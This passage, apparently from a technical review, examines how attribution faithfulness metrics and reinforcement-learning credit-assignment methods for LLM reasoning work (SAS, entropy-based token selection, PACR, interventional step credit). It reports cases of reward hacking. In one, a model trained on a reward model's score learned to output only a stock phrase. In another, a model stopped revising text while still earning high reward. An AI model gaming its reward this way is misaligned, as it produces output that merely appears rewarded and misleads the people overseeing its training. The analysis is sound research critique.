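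A better version keeps the text fixed and changes what the model uses it for. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one image classifier to name the digit and another to name the shape in pictures containing several objects. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each task, and the paper concludes that the outcome of the original test depends on the data. For language, one could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same two-sentence reviews, with labels that depend on the first sentence for one copy and on the second for the other. The text and its probability under the original model would be the same for both copies, so a score that didn't change with the labeling rule couldn't be measuring influence.

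### Metrics that reward high average scores

Published faithfulness results can't replace these tests, partly because some metrics favor certain methods for reasons unrelated to influence. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are an example. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted them to text generation from the earlier *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). The metrics use scores between 0 and 1 and treat each one as a probability. For Soft-NS, a program keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, sets the others to zero, and measures how far the predicted distribution moves:

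$$\text{Soft-NS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the movement caused by removing some of the tokens, and $\Delta_0$ is the movement caused by removing all of them. Soft-NC instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score and reports $\Delta/\Delta_0$, so larger movements count as better.

A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so it does well on Soft-NS regardless of which tokens influence the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows this with Llama on long movie reviews. The paper also proposes its own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention.

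| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second among the eight methods tested because they kept about four times as many words as most of the others.

The corrected versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to make their average equal a target $\pi$. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The result is the area under the curve of the metric against $\pi$, from 0.05 to 0.95. On the same reviews, random scores dropped to last place on π-Soft-NS.

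The correction worked less well for π-Soft-NC. Random scores still beat some established methods on average with both Llama and Mistral, and they ranked first on short review sentences with one of the two models. Random gaps scattered through the whole text may disrupt it more than the same number of gaps concentrated on a few phrases. The paper acknowledges that text with zeroed embeddings may differ from natural text. Replacing the same number of words with fluent alternatives would control for both the amount of text removed and the damage to what remains.

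## Does choosing steps by their own probability select the steps that matter?

Some training methods use confidence scores to decide which steps a model should learn from. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Han Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that ignores a model's least confident steps when its answer is right. This shortened a small model's solutions and slightly raised its accuracy, but ignoring random steps shortened them almost as much. There is little evidence that confidence identified the steps that influenced the answers.

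### Group-relative policy optimization

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several rollouts for the same question and gives each a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training advantage of rollout $i$ measures how far its reward is from the group's average:

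$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose six of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update sums the gradients of every token's log-probability, each multiplied by its rollout's advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the tokens in "Let us work through this step by step" get the same weight as those in the sentence that determines the answer.

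Step advantages could give different steps different weights, but estimating them takes many extra rollouts, which confidence scores avoid.

### Step-level Advantage Selection

Han Wang and colleagues wanted to shorten the reasoning of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found that plain GRPO does this without an explicit reward for brevity if training limits solutions to about 4,000 tokens, because a solution cut off before its answer gets a reward of 0. But the limit also penalizes good reasoning. When they cut solutions of up to 8,000 tokens to 4,000, about 29% of the correct ones failed the check, and most of those had lost only the final answer or the closing steps.

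Step-level Advantage Selection (SAS) treats each paragraph as a step and scores it by the mean log-probability of its tokens. In correct rollouts, it sets the training advantage of the least confident 30% of steps to zero, to avoid reinforcing detours and repeated checks. In failed rollouts, it does the same for the most confident 30%, to avoid penalizing good reasoning that was cut off by the length limit. The affected steps stay in the text, but their tokens no longer contribute to the update.

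The table applies SAS to the notebook problem, treating each sentence as a step. The log-probabilities are again made up. 30% of four steps rounds to one.

| Step | Mean log-probability | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let us work through this step by step." | −0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Third and sixth free, so paid: 5." | −2.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| "5 × 4 = 20." | −0.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
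| "The answer is 20." | −0.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

SAS drops the decisive sentence and keeps reinforcing the idle one. It does better on a failed rollout where the mistake, "so paid: 6", is written in the same clipped style. There it penalizes the mistake and protects the confident final sentence. If the model had worded the mistake smoothly and confidently, SAS might have protected that too.

Dropping the decisive sentence may do little harm in this case, because the model was already likely to work out the 5. Dropping a doubt that leads the model to find a mistake is riskier. Han Wang and colleagues count "self-doubt detours" among the steps only weakly related to the outcome. But in correct responses from the thinking model that Du and colleagues studied, steps that manage uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, along with calculations. They didn't report how confident the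 model was in these steps, so it's unclear how many of them SAS would drop.

### What random selection achieves

The next table gives averages over five math benchmarks. The efficiency score is the fraction by which training shortened the solutions plus three times the fractional gain in accuracy, both relative to the original model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
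| None (original model) | 52.37% | 5,118 | 0.00 |
| Plain GRPO | 53.61% | 3,775 | 0.33 |
| SAS | 54.54% | 3,407 | 0.46 |
| SAS with random steps | 53.37% | 3,455 | 0.38 |
| SAS with single tokens instead of steps | 53.46% | 3,439 | 0.39 |
| SAS in correct rollouts only | 53.90% | 3,366 | 0.43 |

SAS used 368 fewer tokens than plain GRPO, and the version that selected steps at random used 320 fewer, so nearly 90% of the extra shortening didn't depend on confidence. SAS was more accurate, however, scoring 1.2 points higher than random selection and 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO. Random selection scored slightly lower than plain GRPO.

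About three quarters of the lead over random selection comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. Han Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose which checkpoint to report, so its score isn't an independent test. Leaving out AIME 2024 reduces the lead over random selection to 0.8 points and hardly changes the lead over plain GRPO.

The choice of 30% matters more. Accuracy was 53.5% with 10% of steps dropped, 53.4% with 50%, 53.2% with 70% and 53.1% with 90%, all slightly below plain GRPO. Dropping 10% instead of 30% lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, almost as much as choosing steps at random instead of by confidence. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so part of the lead at 30% could be luck.

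All the experiments start from the same small model. On three benchmarks outside math, SAS had a larger lead over plain GRPO, averaging 38.3% to GRPO's 36.6%, but the paper gives no results for random selection on those benchmarks.

### An nDCG of 0.90

To check whether confidence reflects the quality of a step, Han Wang and colleagues compared it with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. They used 8,000 solutions to MATH-500 problems and measured agreement by nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure for search results. For $n$ steps sorted from most to least confident, where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for the step in position $i$,

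$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum with the steps in the best possible order}}.$$

The result was 0.9022, which the paper describes as strong agreement. But the paper reports no value for a random order, and a random order can score very well. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the reward model gives nine of them 0.9 and one 0.1.

| Position of the poor step | nDCG |
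|---|---|
| Last (best order) | 1.00 |
| Seventh | 0.99 |
| Random, on average | 0.97 |
| First (worst order) | 0.85 |

In this example, 0.90 would be worse than chance. A common variant counts only the first few positions, which lowers the random average to 0.91, still above 0.90. The baseline depends on the scores, though. If five steps scored 0.9 and five scored 0.1, a random order would average 0.81 over the full list, and 0.90 would be a real improvement. The first example may be closer to the actual data, because DeepScaleR solves 86% of MATH-500 problems and most of its steps are probably sound.

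nDCG also gives little weight to the end of the list, which is where SAS chooses the steps to drop from correct solutions. With the poor step in seventh place, SAS would drop the three good steps below it and keep the poor one, although the nDCG is 0.99.

### Does the reward model favor fluent text?

Agreement with a process reward model would also mean less if that model responded to fluency. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model by editing questions and solutions and measuring the change in its score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

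| Edit | Mean change in score |
|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". That seems too strong for this model, because changing a number in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet the score fell by 0.85. The model may still score fluent text higher. Rewording had little effect, but GPT-4o wrote the new versions, so they were probably as fluent as the originals. A better test would compare ordinary wording with awkward wording.

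The evidence on other reward models is mixed. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are labeled correct. *CoLD* (2025) found that longer versions of a step tend to score higher even with the same content. In *Reward Under Attack*, however, wordiness had almost no effect.

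Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small model with GRPO, using the Qwen reward model's score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earns a high reward because the reward model is meant to detect the first error, and the sentence contains no errors. It is almost identical to the idle sentence in the notebook problem.

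A stock phrase can therefore get both a high reward-model score and a high confidence score. The two scores may agree on such steps even though neither measures how much the steps influence the answer.

### Training on the uncertain tokens instead

A well-known method does almost the opposite of what SAS does in correct solutions. Shenzhi Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, train only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. In over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, they found that about half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had one above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens included many connectors, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose". They call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can continue in different directions at those points.

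Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates on all tokens. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens, all tokens | Tokens, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training Qwen3-8B only on the other 80% of tokens, which have lower entropy, substantially lowered its performance. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement from this kind of training.

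When the entropy is below 0.01, the token the model writes usually has a probability above 0.99, so the factor $(1-p_y)$ in the gradient formula makes its gradient tiny. These tokens, which are half of the total, therefore contribute almost nothing to the update even when training includes them. This helps explain why training on the top 20% can match the full set and why training on the bottom 80% helps so little, but it doesn't explain why the two larger models improved by 3 to 4 points.

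The main experiments didn't include training on a random 20% of tokens for comparison. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) made that comparison and found that training on high-entropy tokens worked substantially better than training on random ones on AIME 2024. On questions that require reasoning about images, it worked barely better than training on random tokens and worse than training on all tokens.

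Shenzhi Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering it only at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy more than lowering it only elsewhere, and raising it at those positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere. This intervention shows that the model benefits from variety at high-entropy positions. But low-entropy positions include the middles of words and formulas, where almost any other choice is a mistake, so the result doesn't show that a particular "however" or "thus" changed an answer.

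### Unlikely tokens have outsized gradients

The factor $(1-p_y)$ also determines which tokens dominate an ordinary GRPO update. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions about the network, the norm of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to this factor. They found roughly the same relationship when they measured gradients while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles.

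Updating the model using only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in much the same way as a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in this update than in one that used only those likely tokens. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage became more probable, although the update was meant to raise their probability.

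Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p_y + (1-\alpha)$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token of probability 0.1 keeps 55% of its advantage and a token of probability 0.9 keeps 95%. The second updates the unlikely tokens first, then the likely ones. On the logic puzzles, they report that a smaller model improved over plain GRPO by 35.9% with the first remedy, 38.5% with the second, and 46.2% with both.

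These results suggest another explanation for the accuracy gain from SAS. Suppose the four steps of the notebook solution are equally long, and every token in a step has the probability implied by that step's mean log-probability. If the contrasts are also equal, the decisive sentence contributes 63% of the total gradient length. Dropping it therefore removes much more of the update than dropping a random step, which removes 25% on average. Dropping the most confident step of a failed rollout with the same log-probabilities would remove only about 7%.

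SAS may therefore help by weakening large, noisy updates from correct solutions, regardless of how much the steps contribute to the answer. The comparison with random steps doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of steps but not the size of the update. The masking experiment in *TAME* had the same weakness.

### How opposite rules can both help

The methods differ in how they treat correct and failed solutions. *ACPO* (2026) reverses SAS in both cases.

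| Method | Correct solutions | Failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | Ignores the least confident steps | Ignores the most confident steps |
| High-entropy training | Ignores low-entropy tokens | Ignores low-entropy tokens |
| *ACPO* | Emphasizes uncertain tokens | Puts more of the penalty on confident tokens |

*ACPO* bases its rule on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same AIME problems, with the first real mistake marked in each incorrect one. Entropy was similar in both solutions before the mistake and higher in the incorrect one afterwards. Penalizing uncertain tokens may therefore penalize the confusion that follows a mistake and not the mistake itself. In the notebook problem, that would mean penalizing a confused passage after "so paid: 6" more than the 6.

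Two other papers associate uncertainty with failure. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found more high-entropy tokens in failed rollouts than in successful ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found higher entropy in failed solutions under all six training objectives it compared. It also reports that average entropy doesn't consistently predict which model reasons better. High entropy can therefore occur either at a useful choice or after a mistake.

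Part of the disagreement between SAS and high-entropy training may come from their different goals. SAS is designed to produce short solutions and limits them to about 4,000 tokens in training, while high-entropy training allowed about 20,000 and made solutions 24% to 61% longer. Extra checking that may be worthwhile under the longer limit can cause failures under the shorter one. SAS's own evaluation also stopped at about 8,000 tokens, which favors models that finish early. The cutoff can't explain SAS's lead over random selection, since the two produced solutions of almost the same length.

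*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) offers a more mechanical explanation for the conflict between high-entropy training and the results of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues made 2 updates from each batch of rollouts, while Shenzhi Wang and colleagues made 16. As the model changes, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If the ratio of current to original probability leaves a fixed range in the direction the update favors, the token stops contributing to the update.

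Unlikely tokens reach the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability much sooner than likely ones. In high-entropy training, that limit was 1.28. A token that goes from 0.01 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3 and is removed, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never exceed 1.11. With few updates per batch, unlikely tokens dominate, and reducing their weight can stabilize training. With many updates, the limit removes many of them, and the uncertain tokens that remain are less disruptive. The paper reports this shift in gradient lengths for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on math.

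The explanation is plausible, but the two original studies also used different models and tasks. It doesn't directly cover SAS, which selects whole steps and treats correct and failed solutions differently. The explanation also shows that a selection rule can succeed because of how the optimizer works, without identifying the steps that influence the answer.

### Do the selected tokens influence the answer?

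*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that analyses of token importance can remain correlational if they only rank positions or compare scores with final answers. As a stress test, it adds training on selected tokens. This tests whether the tokens are useful to learn from, but a token can be useful for training without having influenced the solution it came from.

The most direct challenge to entropy as a measure of importance comes from Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*. They divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens (connectors and formatting) and content tokens. If $s$ is the total probability of a scaffold token, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

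$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

The first part, $H_b(s)$, is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. The other parts are the uncertainty about which scaffold token or which content token it would be. In one constructed example, the model is equally likely at one position to write a connector or continue with the content, but the content is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08. At another position, in the middle of a calculation, a connector is unlikely and the content is open, with an entropy of 1.34. Total entropy is higher at the first position.

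In real models trained on math or on another model's reasoning, the scaffold accounted for 26% to 41% of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. Still, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connector carried information about the first content token after it, as one would expect if "however" and "therefore" lead to different continuations. But a different next word may have no effect on the final answer.

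They also shortened finished reasoning by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, then gave the result back to the model and asked for an answer. Between a quarter and a half of the accuracy came from places where the reasoning restated the answer. After they removed those restatements, no scoring method did better than keeping a random continuous block of text. This comparison somewhat favors the block, because continuous text stays readable and scattered tokens don't. It also tests which text the model needs once the reasoning exists, not which choices produced that reasoning.

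Papamichalis and Ruane also ran two preregistered training interventions, and both gave null results. They cite other researchers who similarly found that selecting tokens by entropy did no better than random pruning once they controlled for formatting and numbers.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning and finds that training substantially changes the predictions at only a small fraction of positions. It then inserts the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions, or the reverse, and lets generation continue. The rest of the solution can then change, so this tests whether those choices affect the result. However, it selects positions by how much training changed the model's predictions there, so it doesn't directly test selection by confidence or entropy.

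Uncertainty and influence probably overlap only partly. Many uncertain choices are only about wording. But a step can have a large advantage only where the model might have written something else, so dropping the least confident steps from a correct solution risks removing steps that matter.

Du and colleagues also suggest why dropping some of them might do little harm. With thinking on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end in the right answer at every point, starting before the first step, compared with 24% with thinking off. Such responses may contain few steps that change the outcome. None of the training studies compared the steps it selected with step advantages from rollouts, so it is unknown how many of the selected steps also have large advantages.

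### Confidence as the reward

SAS checks whether the final answer is right and uses confidence only to decide which steps to learn from. Other methods use confidence as the reward, so they need no reference answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes four of them, which all measure confidence at each token, average it over the response and rescale the average. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), measures confidence as self-certainty and uses the result in place of correctness in GRPO. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy instead and reports better reasoning without external supervision.

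Rewarding a model for its own confidence can work if confident solutions are right more often than uncertain ones, which is often true when people use confidence to choose among solutions. But training also changes the model whose confidence supplies the reward, so the model can raise its reward by becoming surer of the same wrong answers or by writing more predictable text. For example, if the model is more confident in the sentence "Let us work through this step by step" than in the rest of a solution on average, adding that sentence would raise the reward without improving the reasoning.

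In GRPO, if all eight rollouts for a question are wrong, a correctness reward scores them equally and provides no training signal. Their confidence still varies, so a confidence reward reinforces the most confident wrong solutions. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even small differences in confidence produce full-sized advantages.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimization can make confidence rewards "increasingly detached from correctness". Another survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), notes that poorly calibrated confidence can reinforce errors. SAS avoids the worst of these problems because confidence can't turn a failed solution into a success. But confidence can still reinforce a sentence that contributes nothing to a correct solution, or protect a confident mistake in a failed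 one.

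## Does rewarding a rise in the answer's probability avoid the problem?

Some training methods score a step by how much it changes the probability of the answer, regardless of how probable the step itself is, so a fluent step that leaves the answer's probability unchanged gets no reward. The idea dates back at least to *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024), which rewards a whole chain of reasoning by the log-probability of the answer given that reasoning. Newer methods apply the idea to single steps. Scoring steps this way removes most of the direct dependence on their wording, but a step can still raise the answer's probability without having determined the answer.

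### The gain from each step

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, stop a solution after each step, add a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and compute the log-probability of the correct answer $Y$ at that point. For a question $q$, the gain of step $h_k$ is

$$C_k = \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_k) - \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_{k-1}).$$

The table shows this for the notebook problem, with made-up figures. The last column gives the step advantage, which is found by letting the model finish its reasoning.

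| Sentence | Chance of 20 if stopped after it | Gain | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (question only) | 0.10 | | |
| "Let us work through this step by step." | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Third and sixth free, so paid: 5." | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0 |
| "5 × 4 = 20." | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| "The answer is 20." | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The decisive sentence has the largest gain, although it has the lowest log-probability of the four. The gain depends on how much of the solution the model has already written. Step advantage depends on whether the outcome was still uncertain, and it is zero for this sentence because the model was going to work out the 5 anyway.

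Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the gain in a form that shows what happens to fluency:

$$C_k = \log \frac{p(h_k \mid q, Y, \text{earlier steps})}{p(h_k \mid q, \text{earlier steps})}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely the step becomes when the model is given the answer. A stock phrase is about equally likely either way, so its gain is near zero. Suppose the clipped wording of the decisive sentence has a probability of 0.001 without the answer and 0.006 with it. Its gain is log 6, or 1.79. A plainer version with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.06 would have the same gain. The cancellation is exact only if the model's probabilities form one consistent distribution, which isn't guaranteed for language models.

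The same formula implies that steps written by a model that already knows the answer have an average gain of at least zero. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a theoretical justification for the reward, on the assumption that such a model would reason soundly. But the model could also just write down the answer, which would produce a very large gain.

### What a gain can miss

A step can state the answer without having produced it. Suppose the model opens with "It's probably 20, let me check", having guessed luckily or taken the answer from a hint in the prompt, and the probability of 20 rises from 0.10 to 0.90. This sentence then gets a gain of 2.2, which leaves almost no gain for the calculation that follows.

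Preparatory steps have the opposite problem, because a plan may not help a model that has to answer immediately. This is probably why forced answering missed the pivotal plan in Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 problem. But some plans do show a gain. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a step that introduces a formula for the sum of a cubic equation's roots has a gain of 4.83.

That gain means the step made the correct answer about 125 times as likely, so the answer's probability before the step was below 1%. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.00125 would give the same gain, but the model would still almost never answer correctly if stopped there.

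The reward also depends on how the answer is worded. If the reference answer is "20 dollars", the sentence "We want the total in dollars" might raise the probability of "dollars" after "20" from 0.3 to 0.9. That is a gain of 1.1 in log-probability (natural log), even though the model would give the same number.

### From gains to a reward

Yoon and colleagues tried two rewards. One, Sparse-PACR, adds a bonus to the usual correctness reward. The bonus is 0.1 times the share of steps with a positive gain, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as one of 4.83.

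Dense-PACR gives each step its own training advantage, based on the discounted sum of its gain and all later gains. It rescales this sum to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the sums for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. Including later gains gives credit to preparatory steps, but also to idle ones. In the notebook example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the sum is 2.02 for the stock phrase and 2.25 for the decisive sentence.

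The baseline in the next table is a GRPO variant that rewards only correct answers. The first three columns of figures show average accuracy on five math benchmarks, and the last is calculated from the separate results.

| Model | Baseline | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR | Dense-PACR's lead without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 0.4 points |
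| Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 2.1 points |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, nearly all of the improvement comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Yoon and colleagues say that they averaged three runs, but all nine AIME scores for their trained models correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be unlikely for averages. They also didn't test the same rewards on randomly chosen steps. The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence that the method finds influential steps.

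### GPT-5's view of which steps matter

Yoon and colleagues got more direct evidence by using an LLM as a judge. They drew pairs of steps from correct solutions and asked GPT-5 which step in each pair was more critical for reaching the answer. It chose the step with the larger gain significantly more often than chance. GPT-5 also sorted correct solutions into coherent and flawed, and the coherent solutions had a larger share of steps with positive gains.

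This shows that gains aren't just noise, since they agree with a capable reader's impression of the text. It can't show that the steps influenced the answer, because nobody changed a step to see what would happen. GPT-5 was also instructed to prefer a step that moves the reasoning closer to the predicted answer or "locks in" that answer. A sentence that only announces the result fits this description and can also have a large gain. Du and colleagues found that language models are poor at identifying the steps that rollouts show to be consequential. Running rollouts on the same pairs would have tested the claim directly.

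Yoon and colleagues also report that correct solutions contain a larger share of positive gains than incorrect ones. This nearly follows from the definition, because the gains add up to the total rise in the correct answer's log-probability, and a correct solution almost always ends with that probability high.

### Adding the model's confidence

If a model abandons a wrong answer but hasn't yet found the right one, the gain can be zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, deal with this by measuring confidence as well. After each step, they have the model write five short answers. Confidence $C$ is based on the entropy of its predictions while it writes them, and is near 1 when the model is certain. Correctness $A$ is the average probability of the correct answer's tokens. The step potential is

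$$\Phi = 1.5\,AC + 0.5\,A - C.$$

The potential is 1 when the model is certain and right, near 0 when it is unsure, and −1 when it is certain and wrong. Suppose an expression of doubt lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.30 while correctness stays at 0.05. The potential rises from −0.85 to −0.25, so the step earns credit it would not have earned from its gain. But the formula can also penalize sound reasoning. In the notebook problem, "Without the offer, 7 × 4 = 28" is a reasonable start, but a model stopped there may confidently give 28, which is wrong.

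The training method rewards increases in potential and penalizes decreases. Once the potential has exceeded 0.9, the method also reduces the outcome-based advantage of later steps by up to half to discourage needless checking. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without step potential | 62.41% | 7,964 |
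| Full method | 63.86% | 6,825 |
| Without confidence in the potential | 62.43% | 6,967 |
| Without rewarding changes in potential | 62.47% | 6,773 |
| Without the reduction after 0.9 | 63.98% | 7,517 |

The gain in accuracy comes from rewarding changes in potential, and most of the shortening comes from the reduction after 0.9. But the accuracy gain depends on the weight given to changes in potential. Lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.1 brought accuracy back to 62.40%, and raising it to 1.0 gave 62.94%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method shortened solutions but was only 0.07 points more accurate than DAPO.

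Wu and colleagues checked the potential by having a much larger Qwen model mark the step where each solution was first complete. In 86% of cases, the potential first exceeded 0.9 at exactly that step. The potential is therefore a good indicator of when the model has solved a problem, but this check doesn't show which earlier steps made the solution possible.

### When the answer is a whole paragraph

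An answer's wording has more effect when the answer is long. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper after a reviewer's comments. They rewarded the reasoning by how probable it made a human-written reference revision. Most words in the reference would be about equally probable after any reasoning, so a few irrelevant differences can decide the total. In their example, the model works out how to restructure the paragraph in one chain of reasoning and gives up in another. The plain total is higher for the second chain, because the better reasoning made a single token, the section number "2", less probable.

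Their solution is to sample several chains of reasoning for the same prompt and give more weight to reference tokens whose log-probability varies more between them. A later version of the paper compares this with unweighted rewards. On paragraph revision, the trained model's win rate against the original model was 49.5% with mean log-probability, 54.3% with mean probability and 57.8% with the weighting. On financial questions with short answers, accuracy for the same three rewards was 66.4%, 66.8% and 67.1%. The smaller benefit there makes sense, because most tokens in a short answer depend on the reasoning.

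A token's probability may still vary between chains because of their wording. If one chain happens to use the word "existing", that word may become more probable in the revision whether or not the reasoning is better. During training on the weighted reward, the model also sometimes stopped revising the paragraph but kept earning high rewards, because the reward depends on the probability of the reference revision and not directly on what the model writes. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by rejecting groups of rollouts whose answers all failed basic requirements, and the win rate rose to 61.6%. They acknowledge that flawed reasoning can still raise the reference's probability.

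### Training the model not to write a step

The methods so far score a step without changing the model's weights. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score that involves changing them. The aim is to avoid two weaknesses of editing the text. Regenerated steps may repair the damage, and retained steps may still contain the removed information.

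To score a step $s_n$, they start from the text before it, $h_n$, and have the model answer immediately. Call this answer $a_n$. They then train a copy of the model for five small updates to make $s_n$ less probable after $h_n$, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on another solution close to the original ones. Finally, they compute the mean log-probability $\ell$ of the same answer after the same text, with the original and the altered model:

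$$c_n = \big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n \mid h_n)\,\big|$$

Interventional step credit measures whether the change that suppresses a step also affects the answer the model would give before that step. Li and colleagues measure the answer without the step in the text, so the score doesn't show the effect of reading it. They assume that the model has already anticipated the step and some of the reasoning after it. If so, a preparatory step can score highly before it has improved any answer.

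The answer $a_n$ may be wrong or differ from the final one. In the notebook problem, a model made to answer before the decisive sentence might ignore the offer and say 28. The score for "so paid: 5" would then be the absolute change in the log-probability of 28, which wouldn't show whether suppressing the step made 28 more or less likely.

Probability can still affect the score. The outcome is a log-probability, so a small change between tiny probabilities can count as much as a large change between higher ones. The intervention also follows the gradient of the step's own log-probability, which gives surprising tokens more weight through the factor $(1-p_y)$. The optimizer's rescaling reduces the effect of the gradient's overall size but not the emphasis on surprising tokens within a step. Li and colleagues don't report how closely the scores follow a step's surprisal or length.

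Restated answers may also be a problem. Suppose a solution has already reached 20 and then adds "So 20 again." Training the model not to write this sentence may directly lower the probability of "20", which would give the sentence a high score even though it is redundant. Li and colleagues exclude the last step that contains the answer, but earlier restatements remain.

### Do high-scoring steps matter more?

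Li and colleagues first tested the scores by pruning 50 correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They deleted a growing share of the lowest-scoring steps and had the model answer from what remained. They compared their score with step entropy (the model's uncertainty while writing a step) and attention mass (how much attention the step receives). Pruning by interventional credit generally preserved more correct answers, especially when they deleted most of the steps.

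Li and colleagues always removed the step with the final answer, but a method that keeps earlier restatements of the answer would still do well on this test. Restated answers accounted for much of the accuracy when Papamichalis and Ruane shortened reasoning in a similar way. Li and colleagues report no results for deleting steps at random or by each step's mean log-probability, so it is unclear how well a simpler ranking would have done.

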